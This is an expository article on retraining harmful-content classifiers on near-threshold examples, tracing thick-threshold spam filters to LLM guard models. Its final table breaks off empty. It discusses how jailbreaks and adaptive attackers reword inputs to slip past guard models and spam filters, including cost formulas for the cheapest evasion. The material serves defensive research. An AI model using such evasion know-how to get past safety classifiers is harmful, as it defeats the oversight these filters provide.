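# Retraining harmful-content classifiers on examples near the decision threshold

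## Scores, thresholds and the examples near them

Boundary-focused retraining updates a content classifier, a program that decides whether to block a message, post or prompt as harmful. Most such classifiers give each item a score and block it if the score exceeds a fixed value, the decision threshold. Ordinary retraining corrects the classifier's mistakes. Boundary-focused retraining also uses items that the classifier judged correctly but scored close to the threshold, in the hope that similar items will later score further from it on the correct side. Spam-filter developers used this method in the early 2000s, and related ideas now appear in the training of guard models, which are classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of a language model.

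Suppose a classifier scores messages from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.50. A message asking when the public library opens scores 0.03. Another, asking how to kill a Linux process that will not stop, scores 0.47. Both are harmless and both get through, so errors alone give no reason to retrain on the Linux question.

One reason is that the next user will word the Linux question a little differently, and because "kill" also occurs in threats, some rewordings will score 0.51. A later update on a real threat may also raise the weight of "kill" and put even the original question over the threshold. Training on the question now, with the label "harmless", lowers its score, so small changes in the wording or the classifier are less likely to put it over the threshold.

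*OSBF-Lua* (Assis, 2007), which describes one of the best spam filters in a 2006 evaluation, gives a different reason for training on correctly classified items near the boundary. These items are hard cases, and a filter that trains on them as well as on its errors meets more hard cases in the same period, so it learns faster. In a small test by Assis that Bill Y. (2004) quoted on a mailing list, training on a wide band of correct items cut average errors from 4.4 to 1.0 but raised the average number of training steps from 4.4 to 16.9. An error count like this doesn't show whether the filter learned faster or became more robust, and the difference matters a good deal once senders start to react.

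### From score to decision

In the survey *Email Spam Filtering*, Cormack (2008) calls a classifier soft if it outputs a score and hard if it outputs only "spam" or "not spam". Many filters compute a score internally, then compare it with a threshold $t$ to produce a hard classification.

The score itself can come from very different machinery. A linear classifier turns each message into a list of features $x$ (which words occur in it, say), gives each feature a weight, and adds up the weights: the score is $\beta \cdot x$. A guard model built on a language model has no such sum to read off. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual substitute. The model is about to write a verdict, either "safe" or "unsafe", and it assigns a raw number $z$ to each of these words. The score is the share that goes to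 "unsafe":

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

A hard classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that it blocks (called over-blocking in moderation), and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. The false positive rate is the fraction of all harmless items that it blocks, and the false negative rate is the fraction of all harmful items that it lets through. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful and harmless items, so false negatives fall and false positives rise.

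The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Spam filters do so well on this measure that researchers usually report the area *above* the curve as a percentage, written (1-ROCA)%. A value of 0.1 means that the harmless item scores higher in about one in a thousand such pairs.

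The area under the ROC curve averages over every threshold, but a deployed filter uses only one. If two ROC curves cross, the filter with the larger area may perform worse at the threshold in use. Assis called a filter that misclassifies more than 1% of legitimate mail "simply unacceptable" and proposed comparing crossing curves only in the region below that limit. Similarly, when a retraining experiment reports only a gain in area, the classifier may not have improved at its deployed threshold.

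### Two kinds of margin

An item's margin is how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary. The Linux question has a score margin of 0.03, and the library question has a score margin of 0.47. In a linear classifier, dividing the score margin by the length of the weight vector gives the margin as a distance. Either measure can change without the other changing.

Take two features with weights 3 and 4 and a threshold of 10. A harmless item with the value 1 on both features scores 7, so its score margin is 3. The weight vector has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, which makes the distance 3/5, or 0.6. Now double both weights and the threshold. The item scores 14 against a threshold of 20, and its score margin has grown to 6, but the distance is 6/10, still 0.6. Every item gets the same decision as before, and it takes exactly the same change in the features to push this one across. A training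 rule that demands a minimum score margin, as the thick-threshold spam filters did, can therefore get part of what it demands from larger weights alone. (In a neural network the boundary is generally curved, and no single division gives the distance.)

How near two scores are also depends on the scale. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost identical as probabilities, but as log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, they are 4.6 and 6.9. This matters for guard models because so many of their scores are close to 0 or 1. On one set of test prompts, Liu and colleagues found that most predictions of Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard, open guard models of that period, had confidence between 90% and 100%. A band from 0.4 to 0.6 would contain few examples from such a model.

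A guard model's confidence is not a reliable estimate of its chance of being right. Liu and colleagues grouped predictions by confidence, measured the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. The best of the guard models they tested on prompts was off by 14.4 percentage points on average. So when a prompt scores far from the threshold, the model may just be overconfident.

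### Three meanings of "borderline"

People call an item borderline because of its score, because of the policy, or because someone has tampered with it. These need not coincide.

A near-threshold example is one that a particular version of a classifier scores close to the threshold, so the set of such examples changes with every update. The Linux question is borderline only in its score. No informed person thinks it is harmful, and the user who wrote it was not trying to evade a filter.

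A case is policy-borderline if informed people disagree about it or the written rule is unclear, whatever its score. How common such cases are depends on the material and on how carefully people read. In figures Cormack collected for email, one developer sorted the same 1,900 messages twice and contradicted himself on three, while volunteers judging messages through a website disagreed with one another about 10% of the time. Disagreement is much more common for hate speech. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of some 20,000 posts that three annotators each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators did not agree on 48.7% of the training posts.

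Muhumuza and colleagues found that a classifier can be confident about posts on which people disagree. A standard model trained on majority labels correctly classified about 80% of the posts annotators agreed on and 58% of the disputed ones. When it misclassified posts that annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence was 0.710. The scores for the three labels sum to 1, so at that confidence no other label can score above 0.29, and a search for near-threshold posts would probably miss many of these. A second model, with a separate output for each annotator, had an average confidence of 0.495 when it misclassified such posts. Whether a disputed post scores near the threshold therefore seems to depend quite heavily on how the model was trained on the annotators' disagreement.

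Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, examined the same relation in three datasets of toxic or offensive posts. They found lower confidence where annotators disagreed more, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45, which means disagreement explains 14% to 20% of the variation in confidence. They defined confidence as the probability the model gave to the majority label, averaged over training, so a post also counts as low-confidence when the model is sure of the *wrong* label. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to, and the correlation may overstate how many disputed posts lie near the threshold.

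The remaining meaning concerns inputs that an attacker has altered to change the decision. For *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), people edited violent passages of fiction until the classifier's score for violence fell below 5%, with instructions to keep the passages clearly violent. Such a passage is the opposite of policy-borderline, because the task requires a clear label. It need not be near-threshold either. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes minimal changes, which are useful for measuring how sensitive a classifier is, from maximum-confidence attacks, which use the whole permitted change to push the input as far as possible onto the wrong side of the threshold. A successful maximum-confidence attack can score as low as the library question, in which case choosing retraining examples by their closeness to the threshold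 will miss it.

Current work on guard models still mixes these senses. *BARRED* (2026), a method for training classifiers on custom policies with generated data, aims for "boundary-challenging cases" and describes them as examples near the decision boundary. But it creates each case from the policy, by choosing an aspect of the rule and a target label and then prompting a language model to write a boundary case that fits. One generated case tests a rule about repeated messages with a user who asks whether adding legs to a bet will "increase" the payout, and then whether it will "decrease" it. The messages are worded almost identically but ask opposite things, so they are not repeats. The case is a good test of the rule, but only running the classifier would show whether it scores near the threshold.

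### Boundary-focused retraining and its neighbours

Boundary-focused retraining means updating a classifier on examples that score near the decision threshold, including those it classified correctly. It is easily confused with four similar practices.

| Method | Which examples | Whose label | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-focused retraining | Near-threshold items, correct ones included | A label already at hand, from users, moderators or a dataset | The weights |
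| Training on errors | Only items the classifier got wrong | Whoever caught the error | The weights |
| Uncertainty sampling | Unlabelled items closest to the threshold | A person, asked after the selection | The weights, once the label arrives |
| Adversarial training | Items altered to make the current classifier fail | The true label, which the alteration must preserve | The weights |
| Moving the threshold | None for training; a labelled sample helps to choose the value | Whoever labelled the sample | The threshold only |

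The Linux question shows how the methods differ. Training on errors ignores it because the classifier was right. Uncertainty sampling and boundary-focused retraining would both select it because its score is near the threshold, but uncertainty sampling does so to ask a person for the label. This directs scarce labelling effort to the examples where it is most useful. Sculley's *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering* studies filters that make this choice as messages arrive, because trustworthy labels may be costly. Boundary-focused retraining assumes the label is already known. But users, who complain about mistakes, rarely write in to confirm a correct decision, so a system that treats silence as agreement will sometimes train on a wrong label.

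Adversarial training starts with a real threat that someone rewrites until the classifier misses it. It selects examples by whether the attacker succeeds, so their scores need not be near the threshold. It overlaps with selecting examples near the threshold when the attacker makes only the smallest change that works.

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 would widen the Linux question's margin below the threshold from 0.03 to 0.08, but it would also let through every threat that scores between 0.50 and 0.55. Because the scores keep their order, changing the threshold only moves the classifier to another point on the same ROC curve, whereas retraining can change the curve itself, for better or worse.

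Developers of SpamBayes, an early statistical spam filter, debated whether to use the same score thresholds for sorting mail and for choosing training examples. In *A spectacular false positive*, a mailing-list exchange, Hooft (2003) reported training on all mistakes, all messages the filter marked "unsure", legitimate mail scoring above 0.02, and spam scoring below 0.99. Tim Peters asked why he did not simply reset his cutoffs to 0.02 and 0.99. Hooft answered that he never looked at anything above 0.90, because it was all spam. A spam message scoring 0.93 therefore went into training without his reading it. Resetting the cutoffs would have made him read such messages even though he already knew they were spam.

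### Who reacts to the classifier

Whether a wider margin helps depends on what the senders do next, and experiments differ in how much they let senders do.

In a non-adversarial test, nobody reacts to the filter. The experimenter holds back part of the data, or plays messages to the filter in the order they arrived, and counts errors. A common version splits a collection into ten parts and tests on each in turn, which Cormack points out assumes that spam does not change over time. He does not think this makes such tests worthless, since every experiment has some limitation. But he notes that spammers routinely installed popular filters such as SpamAssassin and tried their messages on them before sending.

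A fixed attack set contains attacks collected before the retraining, and the same attacks are used for every classifier. Liu and colleagues used a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a language model's safeguards. WildGuard detected them well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 92.8%. The result doesn't show how well it would do if the attackers could revise their jailbreaks after testing them against WildGuard.

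An adaptive attacker tries again against the retrained classifier. Results depend on how many attempts the experimenter allows, how much the attacker can change an item, and whether the attacker sees the score or only learns whether the item got through. *Wild Patterns* recommends gradually increasing the permitted change and plotting the share of attacks that succeed at each level, which is more informative than a single success rate.

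Boundary-focused retraining in particular can make a classifier look much more robust on a fixed set of attacks than it is against an adaptive attacker. For example, a threat might score 0.52 before retraining, and each of a set of small rewordings might bring it down to 0.49, just under the threshold. After retraining, the threat scores 0.70 and the same rewordings bring it down only to 0.66, so the attack success rate on the fixed set drops from 100% to zero. An adaptive attacker would keep editing, and the amount of extra editing needed depends on how far the boundary moved relative to the message. If the retraining mostly enlarged the weights, as in the doubling example, a slightly larger edit of the same kind may be enough.

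## From margin updates to thick-threshold spam filters, 1987 to 2013

Thick-threshold spam filters descend from the perceptron, an algorithm Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958 that learns a linear classifier one example at a time. The perceptron changes its weights only after a mistake. A later version also changes them after correct decisions whose margin is too small, and a proof establishes how wide a gap this training leaves between the two classes. Spam-filter developers adopted much the same rule in the 2000s, but mail filters rarely meet the proof's conditions, so the case for using the rule in them has to rest on experiments.

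### The perceptron with margins

The label $y$ is +1 for a harmful item and −1 for a harmless one. An item's score is the weighted sum of its features, $\langle w, x\rangle$, and the threshold is zero. The score margin, $y\langle w, x\rangle$, is positive when the decision is correct and negative when it is wrong. The perceptron starts with every weight at zero. When $y\langle w, x\rangle \le 0$, it replaces $w$ with $w + \eta y x$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged.

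The perceptron with margins replaces the 0 in this test with a positive number $\tau$. Suppose a harmless message, scaled so that its feature vector has length 1, scores −0.4. The ordinary perceptron does nothing because the decision is correct. With $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 1$, the perceptron with margins subtracts the message's features from the weights because the score margin of 0.4 is less than $\tau$. The same message then scores −1.4.

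*The Role of Weight Shrinking in Large Margin Perceptron Learning* (Panagiotakopoulos and Tsampouka, 2012) traces this algorithm to a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart, and its guarantee to a 1987 paper by Krauth and Mézard. *The Perceptron Algorithm with Uneven Margins* (Li, Zaragoza and colleagues, 2002) lets the required margin differ between the two classes. Spam filters later used this idea to protect legitimate mail.

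The guarantee applies when some linear classifier separates the training examples perfectly. Let $u$ be the unit weight vector that separates them with the widest gap, $\gamma$ the distance from its boundary to the closest example, and $R$ the length of the longest example. Tsampouka and Shawe-Taylor (2005), in *Analysis of Generic Perceptron-Like Large Margin Classifiers*, derive the guarantee by comparing a lower and an upper bound on the length of $w$.

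The lower limit comes from progress towards $u$. Each update adds $\eta y x$ to the weights, and $y\langle u, x\rangle$ is at least $\gamma$ for every example, so the part of $w$ that points along $u$ grows by at least $\eta\gamma$ each time. After $t$ updates,

$$\|w\| \ge \eta\gamma t.$$

For the upper limit, expand the squared length after one update:

$$\|w + \eta y x\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + 2\eta y\langle w, x\rangle + \eta^2\|x\|^2 \le \|w\|^2 + 2\eta\tau + \eta^2R^2.$$

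The inequality holds because the algorithm updates only when $y\langle w, x\rangle \le \tau$. After $t$ updates, therefore, $\|w\|^2 \le (\eta^2R^2 + 2\eta\tau)\,t$. The length has to grow at least in proportion to $t$, but it can't grow faster than $\sqrt{t}$, so the updates must come to an end:

$$t \le \frac{R^2 + 2\tau/\eta}{\gamma^2}.$$

If the algorithm cycles through the training set until it makes no more updates, every example ends with a score margin above $\tau$, which means a distance of more than $\tau/\|w\|$ from the boundary. Putting the largest possible $t$ into the upper limit gives $\|w\| \le (\eta R^2 + 2\tau)/\gamma$, so the final distance is at least

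$$\frac{\gamma\tau}{\eta R^2 + 2\tau}.$$

For $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, the two formulas give:

| $\tau$ | Most updates possible | Guaranteed distance | Share of the best possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.033 | 33% |
| 10 | 2,100 | 0.048 | 48% |

Raising $\tau$ from 1 to 10 allows seven times as many updates and adds 0.014 to the guaranteed distance. No value of $\tau$ raises the guarantee above half of $\gamma$. Panagiotakopoulos and Tsampouka note that the algorithm usually does better than this in practice. They also show that shrinking the old weights slightly at each update can bring the guarantee arbitrarily close to the full $\gamma$. With that change they reached 99% of the best margin on nine large datasets, though they measured margins and running times, not accuracy on new examples.

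The guaranteed distance of 0.048 doesn't cover even a one-word change in a message with 100 distinct words. If the message is scaled to length 1, each word has the value 0.1, so swapping one word for another moves the message by $0.1\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.14. That is more than 0.048, and more than $\gamma$ itself. Most swaps would still be harmless, because they don't move the message straight toward the boundary.

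Tsampouka and Shawe-Taylor point out that a fixed $\tau$ also requires a distance of only $\tau/\|w\|$, which shrinks during training as the weights grow, as in the earlier doubling example. They proposed testing the distance directly, and proved that training still ends as long as the required distance is smaller than $\gamma$. The spam filters continued to test the score rather than the distance.

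A mail filter also processes each message only once, in the order it arrives, and some of the labels are wrong. The limit on updates still holds for a single pass over separable mail, but the distance is no longer guaranteed, because that requires cycling through the messages until the updates stop. Since the limit counts updates after correct decisions as well as after mistakes, a larger $\tau$ doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes.

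### A band around the threshold

Dagan, Karov and Roth brought the thick threshold to text classification in 1997 with *Mistake-Driven Learning in Text Categorization*, which tested it on news articles. They set the threshold at 1 and treated every training article that scored between 0.9 and 1.1 as a mistake, even if the classifier had labeled it correctly. They argued that many linear classifiers may separate the training articles, and that the one that separates them by the widest margin seems most likely to do well on articles it hasn't seen.

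They tested the band on three algorithms, using ten topics from a Reuters collection and averaging the results over two splits of 2,000 training and 1,000 test articles. They measured performance by the break-even point, the value at which precision (the share of articles assigned to a topic that belong there) equals recall (the share of the topic's articles that the classifier finds). Two of the algorithms were versions of Winnow, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. Winnow updates its weights by multiplying them, while the perceptron adds to them. The band raised the break-even point from 64.9% to 69.7% for one version of Winnow and from 63.6% to 65.8% for the other.

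The perceptron's result fell from 65.9% to 63.1%. Dagan and colleagues nevertheless described the results as improvements and used the band in all their later experiments. With two splits, some of the differences may be chance. The band from 0.9 to 1.1 may also have been a poor fit for the perceptron, whose scores grow by addition and may be spread differently. Either way, this first test of a thick threshold on text suggests that the benefit depends on the algorithm and on how wide the band is relative to its scores.

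### Winnow with a 5% band

*Combining Winnow and Orthogonal Sparse Bigrams for Incremental Spam Filtering*, by Siefkes, Assis and colleagues, introduced the band around the threshold to spam filtering in 2004. The filter's features are pairs of words that occur within five words of each other, with a marker for any skipped words. It keeps two sets of weights, one for spam and one for legitimate mail, and every weight starts at 1.0. A message's score for a class is the sum of that class's weights over the features in the message, and the threshold is the number of those features. A message with only new features therefore scores exactly at the threshold.

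Without a band, the filter multiplies the weights of the message's features in the true class by 1.23 if the message's score for that class is not above the threshold. It multiplies their weights in the wrong class by 0.83 if the score for that class is above the threshold. The band extends both rules to every score within 5% of the threshold.

Suppose a spam message with 100 features scores 103 for spam and 90 for legitimate mail. The filter correctly classifies it as spam, and both scores are on the correct side of the threshold of 100. But 103 is between 95 and 105, so the filter still multiplies the 100 spam weights by 1.23, which raises the spam score to 126.7. The score of 90 is outside that range, so the legitimate weights don't change.

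A single update thus moves the message's score far beyond the edge of the band, and it also changes the scores of other messages that share its features. Suppose a second message also has 100 features, shares 30 of them with the first, and those 30 had an average spam weight of 1.03 before the update. Its spam score rises by about 7 points. This helps if the second message is another wording of the same advertisement, but not if it is a newsletter whose score has risen from 97 to 104.

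Siefkes and colleagues tested the filter on 4,147 messages from the SpamAssassin project: 1,397 spam, 2,500 easy legitimate messages and 250 hard ones. They shuffled the messages into ten different orders. In each run the filter started with no training, classified every message in turn, and received the correct label after each decision. The last 500 messages formed the test set, and the 1,000 before them served for choosing the settings. The errors per run, averaged over the ten orders, were:

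| Width of the band on each side | Last 500 messages | Preceding 1,000 | All 4,147 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4 | 8.8 | 73.5 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 4.9 | 54.7 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 5.6 | 57.1 |

On the test set, the 5% band cut errors by about half. The counts are small (34 errors against 16 over all ten runs), and the runs aren't independent because they reuse the same messages. But errors fell in all three columns, and the drop on the test set is larger than any Siefkes and colleagues got there by adjusting the multipliers. The advantage of 5% over 10% is much less certain. Changing the upper multiplier from 1.23 to 1.2 also moved the test errors from 1.6 to 2.2 per run.

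In the 0% row, the filter trains on some correctly classified messages as well as on errors. The filter picks the class with the higher score, so it correctly labels a spam message that scores 98 for spam and 90 for legitimate mail. But it still trains on that message because the spam score is below 100. The experiment therefore compares making a few updates on correctly classified messages with making many more such updates.

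Faster learning could account for most or all of the band's gain in accuracy. The filter without a band misclassified 0.81% of the last 1,500 messages. Siefkes and colleagues also published a learning curve for their best filter, which used the 5% band and a slightly different way of splitting text into words. Its error rate was already down to 0.78% between messages 1,000 and 1,600, so the filter without a band seems to have needed more than twice as much mail to reach a similar error rate. The runs are too short to tell whether the two filters would eventually have performed equally well.

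### TOE, TONE and header reinforcement

Spam-filter developers called training only on mistakes "train on error", or TOE. Training also on correctly classified messages inside a band around the threshold is "train on or near error", or TONE, which is another name for thick-threshold training. The band could be very wide. Assis, Yerazunis and colleagues (2005), in *CRM114 versus Mr. X*, describe four filters they entered in the spam evaluation of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two of them trained on any message that didn't score at least +20 in its correct class, on a scale where each unit is a factor of ten in the odds, so they trained even on messages they had classified correctly at odds of 10<sup>19</sup> to 1.

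Odds like these mean very little as probabilities, because the filter multiplies the evidence from many overlapping word pairs as if they were independent. Assis and colleagues themselves call this a gross abuse of the independence assumption. It produces absurdly extreme odds, so the band has to be wide. A filter can therefore train on a large share of its mail and still, by its own definition, be training near the threshold. The four filters' results were among the best in the evaluation, but they don't show how much the band contributed, because all four filters used some kind of band.

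SpamBayes developers had a similar method, called non-edge training, which skipped only messages with scores near 0 or 1. Baxter (2004), in *notes on sb_server*, reported "vastly improved scoring" after switching to it from training on mistakes and unsure messages. Gibberish spam that used to get through with scores of 0.0 or 0.01 no longer got through. But he had used the new method for only a few hours, on 328 messages. He had also thrown out his old training database when he switched, which could have fixed the problem by itself.

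OSBF-Lua, the top filter at TREC 2006, used plain TONE until that year. Assis then added a step called header reinforcement and named the combination TONE-HR. After training on a message, the filter scores it again. If the score is still near the boundary and has barely moved, the filter trains again on the message's header alone. It repeats this until the score leaves the boundary region, changes by enough, or the filter reaches a maximum number of repetitions. Assis included these limits because too much repetition distorts the scores. A legitimate message that scores +3 might rise to +5 after ordinary training, then to +9 and +14 as the filter retrains on the header. Since the header shows who sent the message and by what route, the effect resembles an automatic list of trusted and distrusted senders.

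On the public TREC 2005 mail, the last version with plain TONE had a (1-ROCA)% of 0.016, and the version with TONE-HR had 0.010. An earlier version with plain TONE scored 0.019, and Assis attributes the improvement to 0.016 to better tuning of the feature weights.

Assis published no TOE result on this mail, although people sometimes cite OSBF-Lua as evidence for TONE over TOE. His figures measure what header reinforcement added to a filter that already trained near the threshold. They suggest that choosing which features to train on helps when a message is hard to classify, which is a separate question from which messages to train on.

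### Moving the band to one side

A band can be centred away from the threshold. OSBF-Lua gives legitimate mail positive scores and spam negative ones, and for TREC 2006 Assis entered versions with a symmetric band from −20 to 20 and versions with a band of the same width shifted to −15 to 25. With the shifted band, a legitimate message that scores 22 is used for training and a spam message that scores −17 isn't, so the filter trains relatively more on legitimate mail. Assis wanted to block fewer legitimate messages because most users mind that more than missed spam.

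TREC's *ofl* results sheet gives the counts for the public English collection, which held 12,910 legitimate messages and 24,912 spam. Assis tried each band with two ways of splitting text into words:

| Band | Text split at | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed | (1-ROCA)% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 to 25 | spaces | 54 | 147 | 0.0540 |
| −20 to 20 | spaces | 87 | 120 | 0.0562 |
| −15 to 25 | spaces and punctuation | 59 | 144 | 0.0597 |
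| −20 to 20 | spaces and punctuation | 91 | 104 | 0.0583 |

In the versions that split text only at spaces, shifting the band saved 33 legitimate messages from being classified as spam but let through 27 more spam messages. In the other pair of versions, it saved 32 and let through 40 more. Assis found the same pattern on TREC's private collections.

The areas hardly differ, and their error ranges overlap almost completely. TREC also calculated each filter's error rates at other thresholds. If both filters that split at spaces had blocked 0.50% of legitimate mail, the one with the shifted band would have missed 0.55% of the spam and the one with the symmetric band 0.57%. So Assis could have got almost the same result by keeping the symmetric band and moving the decision threshold. The shifted band does trade one kind of error for the other, but there is no sign here that it made the filter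 any better at telling spam from legitimate mail.

### How much margin spam filters needed

The runner-up at TREC 2006 was a perceptron with margins. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built this filter at Tufts University and describe it in *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching in Explicit Feature Space with On-Line Linear Classifiers*. It used short runs of characters as features to recognise deliberately misspelled words. The team chose $\tau = 100$ and $\eta = 0.1$ after a parameter search on SpamAssassin mail.

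These settings make the band very wide at first. Every message has length 1, so each update adds at most 0.1 to the length of the weight vector, and no score can reach 100 until the filter has made 1,000 updates. The filter must therefore have trained on each of its first 1,000 messages, however clear-cut they were. The guarantee was also of little use, because with $\gamma = 0.1$ the limit on updates would be 200,100, over five times the number of messages in the English collection.

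Sculley and colleagues warned that too large a $\tau$ keeps the filter from settling until the weights are so big that single updates barely matter, and that too small a $\tau$ leaves a thin margin. They reported no run with $\tau = 0$ for comparison. Other choices clearly mattered. Reading only the first 3,000 characters of each message, instead of up to 200,000 as in the original, cut one version's (1-ROCA)% on English mail from 0.062 to 0.040. Even with the margin, performance on the same mail peaked somewhere between 10,000 and 25,000 messages, then got sharply worse and stayed worse. Sculley and colleagues suggested that the cause might be changes in the mail, a wrong label, or too strong a correction after one odd message, which a wide margin is supposed to protect against.

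The next year, two of the three asked how much of the margin a spam filter could do without. Sculley and Wachman (2007), in *Relaxed Online SVMs for Spam Filtering*, worked with support vector machines (SVMs), which choose the weights by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i.$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the amount by which message $i$'s score margin falls short of 1, and the constant $C$ sets how much these shortfalls matter compared with keeping the weights small. A correctly classified message with a score margin of 0.4 still adds $0.6\,C$ to the objective, so an SVM has a thick threshold built in.

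On 6,034 SpamAssassin messages, performance was consistently high for every $C$ from 10 upwards and fell steeply when $C$ was below 1. A large $C$ pushes the SVM to give nearly every message a score margin of at least 1, even if that takes large weights, and larger weights make the same score margin correspond to a shorter distance. The filters therefore did best when training prioritised the score margin over distance. Sculley and Wachman concluded that maximising the margin was "overkill" for spam. They guessed that some of the most informative features are rare, such as misspelled words, and that an SVM that prioritises a wide margin tends to ignore them.

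They then varied the width of the band. Their full online SVM retrained whenever a new message had a score margin below 1. They lowered this cutoff in steps of 0.1 to 0, where only errors triggered retraining. Results were as good as with the full band when the cutoff was above 0.7. At lower cutoffs, results were slightly worse and training took less computation.

This is a comparison of when to retrain, rather than the missing comparison of TONE with TOE. Every message went into the SVM's store, whether or not it triggered retraining. Each retraining covered the 10,000 most recent messages in the store, with the usual penalty for any that fell short of a score margin of 1. Even with the trigger at 0, the filter still learned from its narrow correct decisions, but only after the next mistake. The result is good evidence that a spam filter needn't respond at once to each narrow decision, but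 little evidence about the effect of leaving such messages out of training altogether.

Sculley and Wachman combined a retraining trigger of 0.8 with two other ways to reduce computation: the 10,000-message store and a single pass of the solver per update. On the larger of two TREC collections, this cut computing time from 242,160 to 24,720 seconds, while the error measure (1-ROCA)% rose from 0.0084 to 0.0090.

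### Borderline robustness or more training

Siefkes and colleagues wrote that the thick threshold produces a classifier that is "more robust when classifying borderline instances". Assis and colleagues repeated the claim a year later, but neither paper tested it. Siefkes and colleagues counted errors over the last 500 messages, the last 1,000 and the whole run, and the TREC evaluations used error rates and ROC areas for entire collections. There is no separate error count even for the 250 hard legitimate messages in the SpamAssassin mail, and those messages are hard because of their content, so they may not be near a particular filter's threshold.

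A proper test would need to fix the set of borderline messages in advance. If each filter defined its own set, the one trained with a thick threshold might have fewer messages near its threshold simply because its scores were more spread out. The test could use messages that a reference filter scored near its threshold, then train two new filters, one with a thick threshold and one without, and compare their errors on those messages. Rewording the messages slightly and counting how many decisions changed would measure robustness more directly.

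It's also unclear whether the choice of messages matters or only the number of updates. In the small test by Assis described earlier, the wide band cut errors but nearly quadrupled the training steps. Siefkes and colleagues didn't report how many updates their filters made, but they varied the strength of each update with the band fixed at 5%. The filter made 62.2 errors per run over all the messages with weak updates (multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9) and 52.4 with strong ones (1.35 and 0.8). Stronger updates therefore prevented about ten errors, roughly half as many as the band did, without any change in the rule for choosing messages.

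However, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Spam Filtering*, applied TONE to naive Bayes, which normally updates its word counts after every message. They report a better (1-ROCA)% from fewer training messages, so training volume can't fully explain TONE's gains. Because their baseline was ordinary naive Bayes, the result supports skipping messages the filter already classifies correctly by a wide margin, but leaves open whether training on narrowly correct decisions adds much to training on errors.

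Testing whether near-threshold messages help more than other extra training would require two filters. One would train on its errors and its near-threshold messages, and the other on its errors and the same number of randomly chosen messages it had classified correctly. None of the spam studies from 2004 to 2007 included the second filter. My best reading of these studies is that thick thresholds probably helped new spam filters learn faster, but some of that gain probably came from extra training that other messages could also have provided.

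## Spammers who respond to the filter, 2004 to 2016

The thick-threshold experiments replayed stored mail, so senders could not react to the filters. Once filters had learned which words were common in spam, real spammers misspelled those words and padded their messages with words from ordinary mail. From 2004 onwards, researchers worked out what drawbacks such changes had for a sender and how a filter could allow for them. Their work makes it clearer when a wide margin helps, because it measures the margin by what the sender has to change.

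### Counting the margin in words

Suppose a linear filter blocks every message that scores at or above the threshold, and each innocent word a spammer adds lowers the score by 0.3. A spam message that scores 0.4 above the threshold needs two such words to get through. One that scores 1.2 above it needs five, because four only bring it down to the threshold, where it is still blocked. If retraining moves a message from 0.4 to 1.2 above the threshold without changing the innocent words' weights, the spammer has to add three more words.

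Doubling every weight and the threshold, as in the earlier example, raises the first message's score margin from 0.4 to 0.8. But each innocent word now lowers the score by 0.6, so two words are still enough. A wide band in score therefore protects the filter only if it is also wide in distance, measured here by the number of words a spammer has to add.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, give a general rule for linear filters. Let the gap be the amount by which a spam message exceeds the threshold, $w_i$ the weight of feature $i$, and $a_i$ the sender's cost of changing that feature by one unit. If features can take any value, the cheapest way through is to change only the feature with the largest ratio of weight to cost, at a total cost of

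$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\max_i |w_i|/a_i}.$$

The filter registers only whether a word is present, so a spammer gains nothing by repeating a word and has to add others, working down from the most innocent. A long list of fairly innocent words is therefore more useful to a spammer than a single very innocent one.

### Classification as a game

How wide the margin needs to be depends on how much a sender will give up to get spam through. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos et al., 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from errors, with the largest loss for blocking legitimate mail. The adversary can alter only spam. It gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and takes a penalty for each change it makes.

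In one version, the adversary gained 20 points for a delivered message and lost 1 for each added word, so it would add at most 20 words. If no word lowers the score by more than 0.3, 20 words lower it by at most 6, and a spam message more than 6 above the threshold isn't worth disguising. Dalvi and colleagues used this reasoning to skip such messages when they computed the adversary's moves.

The game starts with a naive Bayes filter trained on unaltered mail. The adversary knows the filter's weights. For each blocked spam message, the adversary finds the changes that would get it through with the least loss, and makes them if delivery is worth more than that loss. For each incoming message, the updated classifier then identifies the spam messages that the adversary would have turned into it and adds up their probabilities.

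Because a spammer makes no more changes than necessary, the disguised messages end up just below the original threshold. The classifier is therefore made stricter for messages near the threshold that a spammer could have produced by making a few changes to a likely spam message. It may treat other messages with the same score no more strictly than before.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. When blocking a legitimate message counted ten times as much as missing a spam message, the errors were:

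| Adversary's action | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Spam missed, adversary-aware | Legitimate mail blocked, naive Bayes | Legitimate mail blocked, adversary-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
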